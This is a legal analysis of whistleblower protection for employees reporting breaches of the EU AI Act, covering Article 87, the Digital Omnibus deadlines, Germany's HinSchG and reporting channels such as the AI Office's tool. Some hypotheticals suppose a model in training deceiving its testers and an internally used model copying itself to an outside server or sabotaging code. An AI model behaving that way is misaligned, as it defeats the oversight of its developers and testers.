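Article 87 of the AI Act extends the Directive to reports about infringements of the Act and to the protection of the people who make them. Recital 172, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons* prints beside the article, explains that people who blow the whistle on infringements of the Act should have protection under EU law. Recitals, the explanations in an EU law's preamble, create no rights, but courts use them to interpret the articles. Recital 172 would therefore help an employee whose employer argues that Article 87 concerns only reporting channels.

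Because Article 87 refers to infringements in general, it covers every duty in the AI Act, including duties the EU adds later. Article 87 sets no conditions beyond those in the Directive. The Directive's definition of a breach also applies, and it includes likely future breaches and conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule.

A company's duties depend on its role and on whether it makes a model (the trained core of an AI product) or a system (the product itself, such as a chatbot). Most duties fall on the provider, which develops the model or system and brings it to market, and some fall on the deployer, which uses it. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* uses the example of a CV-screening tool, whose developer is a provider and which a bank uses as a deployer. An AI developer that screens its own job applicants with such a tool it has built is both a provider and a deployer.

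### Prohibited practices (Article 5)

Article 5 bans certain uses of AI, including harmful manipulation, social scoring and collecting facial images from the internet to build recognition databases. It also bans systems that infer employees' emotions at work, unless they serve medical or safety purposes. If an AI developer tests a program that reads its own support staff's mood from webcam images, an employee who has seen the results on a manager's screen can report this.

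Two further bans have applied since 2 December 2026, one on systems that generate realistic intimate images, videos or audio of identifiable people without their consent, and one on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The Digital Omnibus, the July 2026 regulation that amended the AI Act, added them. The bans cover "nudify" apps, but the provider of an ordinary image generator also breaks the law if such output is foreseeable and reproducible without major technical changes and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

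The preamble of the European Union's *Verordnung (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the German text of the Digital Omnibus, lists possible safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and using filters. These safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or make it sufficiently unlikely. The provider must also act when it learns that users are getting around them.

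An employee could report, for example, an internal test in which ordinary prompts repeatedly produced nude pictures of real people, followed by a decision to release the generator without a filter. One such picture would hardly be enough, because the output must be reproducible. Testers may sometimes provoke forbidden output lawfully. The preamble accepts such testing for child abuse material if national law permits it and the aim is to check that the system complies with the ban.

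### High-risk systems

The AI Act's most detailed duties concern high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because people use them in a field that Annex III lists. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples. Other systems are high-risk because they are products that need an outside safety assessment under EU law, such as medical devices, or safety components of those products.

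The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, use suitable data, write technical documentation and make human oversight possible. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure. Suppose a program that ranks job applicants places women below equally qualified men, and its technical documentation describes a bias test that nobody carried out. An engineer who knows this could report both the poor data and the false document, but only once these duties apply.

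The German list leaves out equal treatment law. The high-risk duties would also have helped fill this gap from August 2026 for employees who report discriminatory recruitment programs, but the postponement leaves it largely open until December 2027.

Providers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents. The Act's preamble, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX*, says these include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU has postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, but not the duty to report. Until those rules apply, probably no provider has to report an incident under this article.

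The Digital Omnibus also took machinery out of the ordinary high-risk rules. The European Commission must instead add comparable requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. A robot maker's employee who discovers an unsafe AI control system will then usually report a breach of product safety law, which the HinSchG has covered since 2023.

### Transparency (Article 50)

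Providers must ensure that people can tell a chatbot is a machine, unless this is obvious. They must also mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can recognise them, and deployers must disclose deepfakes. A developer would breach the first duty by selling a telephone assistant that denies being a machine when callers ask, and the second by removing the marking from the version for large customers because they had complained about it. In both cases, an engineer could prove the breach with a configuration file and a short message from a manager, without handing over the model.

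### General-purpose models (Article 53)

General-purpose models have their own chapter. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model is likely to belong in this category if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The European Commission's *Article 53*, an online edition of the amended text, sets out four main duties. The provider must:

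- keep technical documentation, including the results of the model's evaluation, for the AI Office and national authorities
- inform companies that build the model into their own products about its capabilities and limits
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content

The provider must write the technical documentation and keep it up to date, even though the AI Office receives it only on request. An engineer can therefore report that her company left failed evaluations out of the documentation, even if the AI Office has never asked for it. Someone who prepared the training data could report that the public summary omits a large collection of pirated books.

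The first two duties do not apply to a model released under a free and open-source licence with public parameters, unless the model has systemic risk. An employee of a small open-source developer therefore cannot report missing documentation as a breach of Article 53, but can report a missing copyright policy.

### Models with systemic risk (Article 55)

The most capable general-purpose models can cause large-scale harm, for instance to public health, security or fundamental rights. The AI Act calls this systemic risk. Providers of such models have four extra duties, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives in full.

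| Duty | Example of a reportable fact |
|---|---|
| Evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously | The company describes adversarial tests in its documentation but never carried them out |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | The model gave usable help with making a dangerous virus, and managers dropped the planned safeguards to meet the release date |
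| Document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay | The company knows that a malfunction of the model disrupted a hospital's emergency care and decides to tell nobody |
| Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks | Former contractors can still download the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model |

These duties come closest to the dangers that worry many AI safety researchers. Koivula and Koch, of the Future of Life Institute and the AI Whistleblower Initiative, use the last duty as their example of what an employee could safely report on from August 2026.

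But Article 55 requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity without defining it, and the state of the art in testing models changes quickly, so two experts could disagree about whether a company tested enough. The employee does not have to settle this before she reports, since reasonable grounds suffice, but she is much safer reporting a test that nobody carried out than one she considers too easy.

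Companies can show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act by following a code of practice or, if they have not joined it, in another adequate way. Breaking a promise in the code, or in the company's own safety policy, is therefore strong evidence of a breach of the Act but is not automatically one. An employee who reports a broken promise has a stronger case for protection if she also names the duty in the Act that the promise was meant to fulfil.

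A company's statements to the authorities can be breaches too. Under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office alone supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as chatbots. The Office can fine the company for answering a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If the company leaves a failed safety test out of such an answer, an engineer can report the omission even if the failure itself broke no rule.

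### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply. In the signed text published by the Council of the EU (2026), the legislators explain that they delayed these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and because keeping the old date would have raised companies' costs too much. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* stresses that the duties that already applied, including the bans and rules for general-purpose models, continued without a break.

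| Duty | Applies from | Products already on the market |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 | No grace period |
| New bans on intimate images without consent and child abuse material (Article 5) | 2 December 2026 | No grace period |
| General-purpose models (Article 53) and systemic risk (Article 55) | 2 August 2025 | Models from before this date must comply by 2 August 2027 |
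| Transparency (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 | Systems from before this date had until 2 December 2026 to mark synthetic content |
| High-risk systems in the fields of Annex III | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | Exempt until the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | Exempt until the design changes significantly |

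Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The Slovenian regulator AKOS notes in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that the grace period for marking synthetic content did not extend to the other transparency duties. Chatbots, for example, have had to identify themselves as AI since 2 August 2026, whatever their age.

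The amendment also weakened Article 4, a smaller duty that had applied since February 2025. It used to require companies to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently. Companies now only have to take measures that support this understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level. An employee can still report a company that does nothing, but would have weak grounds for reporting one whose training achieves little.

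### Reports about duties that do not apply yet

Suppose an engineer reports in December 2026 that her company has no risk management for its program that ranks job applicants. The AI Act does not yet require any, so the company is not in breach. Her report could still qualify if it concerned a breach that is "very likely to occur".

The wording of the Directive leaves room for this, because it covers potential breaches without requiring that the duty already apply on the day of the report. Its purpose also favours protection, because an authority that learns in November 2027 of a planned breach can prepare to act as soon as the duty applies. An employer would reply that a company cannot be about to break a rule that does not yet bind it, and that the authority cannot do anything with the report yet. No known ruling settles the question.

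Even on the generous reading, the engineer needs evidence that the breach is very likely. The more time the company has to correct the problem, the more the engineer has to know about its intentions. A gap in December 2026 shows only that the company has not finished preparing, and it has almost a year left. The same gap in November 2027 would be evidence of a very likely breach if the product were due to go on sale for the first time in January 2028 and managers had rejected risk management in writing as too expensive.

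If the company already sells the program, the grace period for existing products lets it keep selling it after 2 December 2027 without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as it does not change the design significantly. A breach is then unlikely, however badly the program treats applicants. An engineer may therefore find it easier to get protection for reporting a planned product that has harmed nobody than for reporting a faulty one that thousands of employers use.

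According to the preamble of the Digital Omnibus, a company avoids the duties for later units if it lawfully placed a single unit of the same type and model on the market before the deadline. A company might therefore sell one copy to a friendly customer on 1 December 2027 to exempt all later copies. An employee could try to report this as conduct that obeys the wording of the rule but defeats its purpose. She would have a weak case, because the legislators themselves made the first unit decisive.

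The future duty is more certain for older general-purpose models. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reprints the amended articles, confirms that providers of models from before 2 August 2025 must comply by 2 August 2027, whether or not they change the model. If such a provider plans to keep its model on the market but has deleted the records it needs for the technical documentation, it is already very likely to be in breach when the deadline arrives.

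An employee who is wrong about when a duty starts may still be protected if her mistake was reasonable. A software engineer who relied on an old guide giving August 2026 as the start of the high-risk duties could plausibly argue that the mistake was reasonable, but the company's own AI lawyer probably could not.

The engineer can also look for a breach of another law. Some AI matters may fall under rules on product safety, consumer protection, personal data or information security, the European Commission said, as quoted in the Law Society Gazette's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. For example, the program that ranks applicants processes personal data, so she might be able to report a breach of data protection law today.

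### Research before release

The AI Act mainly regulates products and does not cover most research done before their release. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model or system on the market or into service. It does not exempt tests in real-world conditions, such as trying a system on job applicants. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

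Suppose researchers discover that a model they are still training deceives its testers. While the company is only studying the model, this discovery is normally not evidence of a breach. But if managers schedule its release for next week and decide to skip the risk mitigation that Article 55 requires, the researchers can report the breach before the release, because it is very likely to occur.

### Models used only inside the company

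It is less clear which rules apply if a company never sells a model but uses it every day, for instance to write software or help train other models. The model could copy itself to an outside server or sabotage the company's code even if no customer ever had access to it.

The AI Act's definitions weigh against covering models that a company uses only internally. Placing a model on the market means making it available on the EU market for the first time, and a company that reserves a model for its own staff does not supply it to anyone. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, concludes from these provisions that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market. A company could also argue that its internal use is part of development, because it learns from that use how to improve the model.

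The best argument for coverage comes from recital 97. As the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains, a model also counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Under the AI Act's definitions, a provider can put a system into service for its own use. The Commission makes an exception only if three conditions are met together:

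- the company uses the model for purely internal processes that are not essential for a product or service to others
- the use does not affect the rights of natural persons
- the model has no systemic risk

A model with systemic risk cannot meet the last condition. A less capable model may still fail the first, for example if the company needs the model to run a service it sells.

Two other passages support this reading. Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that stem from a model's development, which it lists separately from marketing and use. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must also notify the Commission when they are developing a model with systemic risk. This early notice would be of limited use if the Commission had no authority over the model until its release.

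Opponents can answer each of these points. A recital cannot extend a definition in the binding text. Recital 97 also presupposes a system that the company has put into service, so it would not cover researchers who experiment with the bare model. Article 55 applies only to providers of general-purpose models, so whether it applies depends again on the definition and its exception for research and development.

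The case for coverage is stronger where employees use a model with systemic risk in their routine work. Recital 97 deals with this situation, and calling every task that staff do with a finished model "development" stretches the word. The case is weak for a model that a few researchers are still studying. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether risks that arise only from internal use qualify for protection, and no court is known to have ruled on the question.

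This uncertainty matters less to the whistleblower than to the authority that wants to act on her report. She needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the AI Act applies, and she can cite the Commission's explanation. But her report must concern a breach, and using a powerful model internally is not in itself a breach. She could report, for example, that the company has never assessed what the model might do with its access to the company's servers.

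### Military AI and a German defence company

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems that public or private organisations market or use "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* explains that the legislators excluded these systems because national security is the responsibility of the member states and public international law is better suited to military matters.

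The exclusion covers only systems supplied or used exclusively for the excluded purposes. If a company sells the same image-recognition system to the army and to a mountain rescue service, the AI Act applies to it. The Act also applies to a system sold to both the army and the police, because law enforcement is not an excluded purpose. According to a post on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law blog, national security is difficult to separate from public security in practice. An employee may therefore not know whether an authority is using her company's product for an excluded purpose.

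An engineer at a German company that makes only target-recognition software for army drones might find that the software often mistakes ambulances for military vehicles. In a civilian high-risk system, this could one day breach the duty of accuracy. But the AI Act does not cover her company's software, so Article 87 does not help her, and the dates in the table above do not apply to her.

The HinSchG may still protect her, because its list of reportable violations covers much more than AI. But its national security exception (§ 5) excludes many reports from a company like hers.

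| What the employee suspects | Is it on the list in § 2 HinSchG? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The company invented test results to win an army contract | Yes, if it is fraud | The test results may be military information |
| A manager bribed a procurement official | Yes, as a crime | Few, if payment records are enough |
| The company exported weapons software without a licence | Yes, if it is a crime | Technical details and the customer's identity may be secret |
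| The company endangered staff during test flights | Yes, if a crime or a fineable breach of a rule that protects life or health | The place and the equipment may be secret |
| The company secretly monitored its staff's private messages | Yes, under data protection law and possibly as a crime | Hardly any |
| The software is dangerous, but the company broke no law | No | No covered breach |

An employee's protection thus depends as much on the content of her report as on the law the company broke. A bookkeeper who reports a bribe with bank statements has a good chance of being protected. An engineer who reports fraud may have to describe how and under what conditions the software failed, and her employer can then argue that the whole report falls outside the HinSchG. She can reduce this risk by leaving out technical details that the reporting office does not need. § 5 allows her to use classified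 documents only in one narrow case.

The Directive covers breaches of the EU's defence procurement rules, but not breaches involving contracts that a state has exempted from those rules to protect its essential security interests. Koivula and Koch point out that EU courts interpret the treaty provision behind this exemption strictly. An employer therefore cannot rely on the exemption merely because the customer is the army.

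If the ambulances are the engineer's only concern and nobody has lied about them, she has to rely on freedom of expression and the Heinisch case law. The danger to civilians would count in her favour, but a court could give great weight to military secrecy.

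## August 2024 to August 2026: from a gap in protection to explicit cover

Article 87 of the AI Act, which brings reports about breaches of the Act under the Directive, did not apply during the Act's first two years in force. The bans on certain AI practices applied from February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. Until the summer of 2026, an employee who reported a breach of these rules had statutory protection only if the same conduct also broke another law on the Directive's list or the German list.

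### Why Article 87 came late

The gap resulted from the AI Act's timetable. The bans and the model duties applied before the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, but the enforcement chapter, which contains Article 87, did not. The European Commission also could not fine model providers before August 2026.

An early report about a model would therefore have reached an authority that could not yet punish the provider. This makes the timetable easier to understand, but it did not help employees. An engineer who found in autumn 2025 that her company had skipped a safety test could not be sure the evidence would still exist a year later.

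The Directive's annex did not protect her either, because the AI Act did not amend the annex to include itself. The Act's full title lists the nine laws it amended, and the Whistleblowing Directive is not among them.

### AI reports that other laws already covered

Suppose an employee learned in March 2025 that her company was using webcam images to read the mood of its support staff. The AI Act's ban on this practice had applied for a month, but she had no protection for reporting a breach of the Act. Because the images were personal data, she could report the same facts as a breach of data protection law, which both the Directive and the HinSchG covered.

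Other AI problems fell under other fields on the list. A talking toy that tells children where to find matches could breach product safety law, and a shop that publishes fake customer reviews written by a chatbot could breach consumer law. Network security rules helped a whistleblower only if the company ran a service they regulate, such as cloud computing, and developing a model did not count as one.

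An engineer was in a worse position if she discovered in October 2025 that her company had never run the adversarial tests described in its documentation. Article 55 already required such tests for models with systemic risk. But skipping them involved no personal data and misled no consumer, and the product safety laws in the annex did not require them. Unless the company had also committed a crime, for instance by deceiving a customer about the tests, she had to rely on the older case law.

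The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies, saw less of a gap. It argues in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) that the Directive already covered the AI Act because the Act is a product safety law. This is doubtful, because the Act is not among the product safety laws listed in the Directive's annex. Article 87 would also have been largely unnecessary if AIWI were right.

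The argument was stronger in Germany, where § 2 HinSchG lists "product safety and conformity" as a field without naming each law. A German court could have placed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems in this field. Including the duties of model providers would have been harder, because some of them concern copyright rather than safety.

An employee who relied on AIWI's argument could also have claimed that, even if the argument was wrong, she had reasonably believed her report was covered. Her employer would have replied that the European Commission had publicly warned that such reports were not covered.

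### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

The warning came with a new online reporting tool, which the AI Office opened on 24 November 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems* (2025). The tool is for people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models or to certain AI systems. They include employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies, according to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026). Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, says people can also report companies that only use an AI system, if the AI Office supervises that system directly.

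Since July 2026, the AI Office has supervised AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines, such as Instagram, YouTube and Google Search, in addition to most systems that a company builds on its own model (PPC Land, *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*). If a small firm builds a recruitment program on another company's model, however, national authorities supervise the program.

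A whistleblower can write in any official EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, she can use a secure inbox to follow the progress of her report and answer questions without revealing who she is. The AI Office promises to:

- confirm receipt within seven working days
- state within 14 working days whether it is responsible
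- give feedback on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases

Only three members of staff receive the reports, and they need the whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. AIWI praises the Office for voluntarily accepting the confidentiality standards that the Directive sets for national authorities, and says no EU-level body had done so before. AIWI is not neutral, because it had advised the Office on the tool's policies. It also says it cannot verify how the safeguards work in practice.

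According to Pingen, the Commission acknowledged that the Directive would not automatically protect people who reported breaches of the AI Act before 2 August 2026, and that confidentiality was their main safeguard until then. But confidentiality protects people only as long as their employer cannot work out who made the report. If only three people knew about a failed test, their manager could guess which of them had reported it, even if the report was encrypted. People who reported breaches were also still bound by any secrecy agreements, because the Directive's immunity did not yet apply.

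The tool also invites information about any activity at a model provider that could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust, even if it does not breach the AI Act. Since August 2026, an employee who uses the tool to report a lawful but dangerous practice may therefore get a careful reply from the AI Office but have no claim under the Directive if her employer dismisses her.

The Commission's page on the tool gives no figures on its use, so it is unknown how many people took the risk of reporting before August 2026 or whether the AI Office has acted on any of their reports. There was some demand before the launch, though its extent is unclear: two insiders at leading AI companies told AIWI in a survey that they would value an official channel. One of them wanted to feel certain that sharing information through it was authorised.

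### What companies promised in the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI offered employees another possible safeguard during the gap. Independent experts wrote this voluntary guide to complying with Articles 53 and 55, which was published on 10 July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Under Commitment 8 of that chapter, companies agree to assign responsibility for these risks internally and, under Measure 8.3, to promote a "healthy risk culture".

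According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025), Measure 8.3's examples of such a culture include telling workers every year about the company's whistleblower policy and making the policy easy to find, for instance on the company's website. Another example is not retaliating against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks, if they have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true.

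In one respect this goes further than the Directive, because a systemic risk need not involve a breach of law. But non-retaliation is only one example of a healthy risk culture, so a company could argue that its culture is healthy for other reasons. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) was stricter and made non-retaliation a separate commitment.

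According to the preamble of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), Measure 8.3 does not affect duties under the Directive and Article 87. The Code also states that following it is not conclusive evidence that a company complies with the AI Act.

An employee cannot normally sue her employer for breaking the Code, because she is not a party to it. She may have a better chance if the company also publishes its own policy and promises its staff that it will not retaliate. A German labour court could treat such a promise to the whole workforce as part of her employment contract.

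Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. Meta refused, saying that the Code restricts innovation. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Anthropic and the German developers Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains Measure 8.3. Neither Meta nor any of the large Chinese developers is on the list.

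Few AI developers had made clear promises to whistleblowers by the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rated the documents in which twelve developers explain how they manage severe risks. On whistleblower protection, eight scored 10 percent or less. OpenAI scored 25 percent because it had a whistleblower policy but did not commit to non-retaliation. xAI scored 75 percent, partly because it promised to protect people who tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. The scores cover only written commitments, not how the companies treat employees who report something.

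The European Commission has since published guidance on Commitment 8, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026). It concentrates on how companies should divide responsibility for risks, because this part of the commitment most needed clarification, and covers Measure 8.3 in less depth.

### Germany adds the AI Act to its list

Germany closed its gap four days before Article 87 began to apply. The *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), dated 22 July, appeared in the Bundesgesetzblatt on 28 July and took effect the next day. Its longest part, the KI-MIG, names the German authorities that supervise AI. Article 2, which is much shorter, adds a number 10 to § 2(1) HinSchG to cover breaches of "provisions of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689", the AI Act.

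The Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the government's bill of 9 March, gives only a brief reason for the addition, which is to ensure that the HinSchG applies to reports and disclosures about the AI Act, as Article 87 requires. Germany was already late with the bill, because it should have named its AI authorities by August 2025.

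Number 10 makes the law much easier for people at AI developers to use, because they do not have to check whether the broken rule protects life, health or the rights of employees, as they must for fineable offences outside the listed fields. An employee can report a company for keeping incomplete documentation on a general-purpose model, even if the missing pages concern copyright.

An employer would have only a weak argument that number 10 covers just the original text of the AI Act and not the bans that the Digital Omnibus added, such as the one on "nudify" apps. Article 87 covers the whole AI Act as it now stands, and German courts must interpret the HinSchG accordingly. A small doubt remains because number 10 mentions no version of the AI Act, while other parts of the July law do. The rules on fines refer to the version of 13 June 2024, and an amendment to the social code refers to the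 version "as currently in force".

Article 2 also contains no special rule for earlier reports. Suppose an engineer reported missing adversarial tests in June 2026 and her employer dismissed her in September. Under § 33 HinSchG, her protection depends on what she could reasonably believe when she made the report, and the AI Act was not yet on the list then. She may therefore have no protection, even though her employer dismissed her after the change.

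She could have improved her position by reporting the tests again in August, since the HinSchG also covers past breaches. But if her employer can prove that it had already decided in July to dismiss her, the second report will not help her, as the Hamburg case shows.

### Does Article 87 protect employees where national law is silent?

Other member states may have been slower to add the AI Act to their whistleblower laws. Koivula and Koch expected some to lag behind. The few states whose laws already protected reports about any breach of EU law did not need to add it. Where the Act is missing from the national list, an employee may have to explain to a court why she should still be protected.

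She cannot enforce the Directive itself against a private employer, but a researcher at a public employer, such as a state university, can directly invoke any of the Directive's provisions that are clear and unconditional.

But Article 87 is part of a regulation, so it applies directly. The employee could argue that it makes the Directive's rules directly applicable whenever someone reports a breach of the AI Act. The article says unconditionally that the Directive "shall apply" and leaves member states no discretion. Some of the Directive's rules, such as the reversed burden of proof, are precise enough for a court to apply directly.

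The employer would reply that Article 87 makes the Directive apply as it is, and that the Directive consists largely of instructions to the member states. Article 19, for example, requires states to prohibit retaliation but does not itself address employers. The Directive also leaves the penalties and many details of the remedies to national law, so a company cannot tell from the Directive exactly what it will owe an employee it dismisses.

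The employer probably has the better argument against applying the whole Directive directly, but the employee does not need the whole Directive to apply directly. Every member state now has a whistleblower law that bans retaliation, and in her case only the AI Act is missing from the list of covered breaches. National courts must set aside national rules that conflict with a regulation. She could therefore ask the court to disregard the limits of the list and apply the rest of the national law to her report.

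Under this solution, a court could declare a dismissal void, but an authority could hardly fine the employer, because a penalty needs a clear legal basis at the time of the act. Article 87 also cannot create a missing reporting office. In Ireland, people can report to specialised public bodies or to a general commissioner, but Koivula and Koch noted that the country had not yet chosen a specialised body for AI.

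No known court ruling has decided the question. An employee who loses could seek damages from her government for failing to change the law, but the conditions are strict and she would not get her job back. In a country that has not amended its list, she is safer if the conduct she reports also breaches a law on the list.

### A report from Munich

In Germany, the amendment has settled whether reports about the AI Act are covered, but where to send them is still not obvious. Suppose that in September 2026 an engineer at an AI developer in Munich with 400 employees discovers that the access key to the server holding the weights of the company's most capable model is in a chat channel. About 150 people can read the channel, including an outside contractor's staff. The model has systemic risk, so Article 55 of the AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity. The head of security tells her that the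 company will change the key after the next release, in four months.

An engineer can reasonably believe that this falls short of "adequate", whatever the term's exact meaning. A screenshot of the channel and the reply from the head of security are enough to show the problem. She should black out the key, because the authorities do not need it to understand the breach.

| Recipient of the report | Does the HinSchG protect her? | What can the recipient do? |
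|---|---|---|
| The company's internal office | Yes | Investigate and have the company change the key |
| Federal reporting office | Yes | Question the company and pass the case on |
| Bundesnetzagentur | Not under the rules on reporting channels | Little, because it supervises AI systems and not models |
| AI Office | Yes | Investigate the model and demand changes; the Commission can also fine the company |

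**The employer.** Her conversation with the head of security probably does not count as a report, because he does not run a reporting office. She should therefore write to the internal office, which a company of this size must have. This is the fastest way to solve the problem, since the company can change the key within minutes. But the internal office may only be able to recommend the change, and the managers who want to wait until after the release may overrule it.

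She can also go to the Federal reporting office without telling the company. Before July 2026 the office might have had to reject her report, but it can now accept it as a report about a breach of the AI Act. It can ask the company for information to check whether the report is sound, but it cannot order the company to protect the model better because it does not supervise AI developers.

The reporting office would have to involve the AI Office, which is responsible for general-purpose models. Koivula and Koch expect national authorities to refer such cases to European bodies where necessary. This takes time, and the staff in Bonn first have to recognise that the case concerns a model and not an AI system. The government's bill sets out the additional costs for six federal authorities, but not for the Federal Office of Justice, which houses the reporting office.

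The Bundesnetzagentur is Germany's main AI supervisor, but the July law did not make it an external reporting channel under the HinSchG. A complaint to its central complaints office under § 8 KI-MIG is not a whistleblower report.

The government's reasons for § 8 refer to Article 85 of the AI Act, under which anyone can complain about a breach, even if they have no connection with the company. The complaints office is meant to save people from having to work out which of several authorities is responsible. A rejected job applicant could use it to complain about a recruitment program. § 8 does not mention whistleblowers, protection against retaliation or keeping the complainant's name from the company.

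The KI-MIG also applies only to AI systems, so the Bundesnetzagentur could not order the Munich company to secure its model. The agency's staff might still forward the message, because the agency is Germany's central contact point for the AI Act, and the government's reasons describe that role as coordinating between Germany and the AI Office.

If the company dismissed the engineer after such a complaint, she would have to rely on the older case law. Her case would be stronger because she had raised the matter with the head of security first. She could also argue that she became protected once her message reached the Federal reporting office or the AI Office, but the HinSchG would not protect her for the time before that.

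The separation also affects employees who report AI systems. If the engineer had found a prohibited function in a program that the Bundesnetzagentur supervises, the agency could have stopped the company. But to be sure of her protection, she would still have had to report to the Federal reporting office and wait for it to pass the case to the agency.

Employees in the financial sector have a more direct way to report. BaFin supervises AI systems that banks and insurers use in direct connection with their regulated business, and it already runs an external office for whistleblowers. The July law does not state that this office also handles breaches of the AI Act, but BaFin is already responsible for reports about these companies, which suggests that it does.

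The case for keeping a single general office is that employees do not have to know which authority supervises their product, and that its staff have experience in protecting identities. But a specialist could recognise an urgent danger sooner, and the government planned about 43 additional posts for the Bundesnetzagentur's work on AI. The financial supervisor and the cartel office already combine supervision with a protected reporting channel. The government must review the new structure of AI authorities within 18 months of the law's entry into force, by the end of January 2028, and could then reconsider whether to keep a single office.

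**The AI Office** is the only one of the three authorities that can act on the breach itself. It can demand documents, evaluate the model and require the company to improve its security. The Commission can fine the company up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The HinSchG also protects reports to the responsible EU bodies, so the engineer keeps their protection against dismissal when reporting to the AI Office.

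Koivula and Koch thought reports through national authorities would probably receive the strongest protection. They wrote before Germany changed its law, when it was still unclear how the AI Act's reporting channels would work. The advantage of national reporting is now small for the Munich engineer, and the AI Office has the expertise and powers that the Federal reporting office lacks.

The engineer needs to use the whistleblower tool, however. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*, which the AI Office also runs, excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55 and requires people to give their names. A separate channel accepts complaints about these articles, but only from companies that build their own products on someone else's model. According to PPC Land, the company complained about can gain access to the file in that procedure.

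If she uses it anonymously, she should keep her access to the secure inbox, because in a dismissal case its messages may be her only evidence that she made a report.

It is less clear whether a report to the AI Office is enough if she later wants to go to the press. § 32 HinSchG normally requires an unsuccessful external report first, and the Act uses "external report" for reports to the German offices. She could argue that the Directive treats reports to EU bodies in the same way, but no court is known to have confirmed this. To keep open the option of going to the press, she can also send the same report to the Federal reporting office on the same day.

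## Inside AI companies: size, corporate groups, borders and secrecy agreements

The engineer in Munich, who had a German contract with a German company of 400 people, is the easiest case under the HinSchG. Other people at AI developers work for a start-up of twenty, for the German subsidiary of an American laboratory, or from a flat in Berlin on a contract written in San Francisco. Many have signed confidentiality agreements, and some hold shares worth several years' salary. Some have no internal reporting office, and German law does not govern every dismissal.

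### Companies with fewer than 50 workers

The threshold of 50 workers in § 12 HinSchG determines only whether an employer must have an internal reporting office. The ban on retaliation applies to employers of any size. An engineer at a start-up with 20 workers who tells the AI Office that her company has no copyright policy for its model has the same protection against dismissal as someone at a company with 2,000.

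Employers count the staff they usually have, so a few temporary hires before a release do not change the count. Under § 3(8), as printed in the Bundesgesetzblatt, the count includes trainees and formally self-employed people who depend economically on the company. A developer with 45 employees and eight such freelancers therefore needs an internal office.

The Act's staff threshold applies to each employer separately. Published headcounts often cover a whole group, including its offices abroad, so they may not show whether the German employer reaches the threshold. Black Forest Labs, for example, has offices in Freiburg and San Francisco, and anyone employed by a separate American company would not count toward the German employer's total.

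The exemption saves small companies some cost but makes it riskier for their staff to raise concerns internally. If the engineer at the start-up tells the founder about the missing copyright policy and he dismisses her the next day, she cannot use the presumption of retaliation because she did not go to a reporting office. She has to rely on the older case law. If the company has no more than ten employees, she also lacks the general protection against dismissal. Her safest first step is to write to the Federal reporting office or the AI Office.

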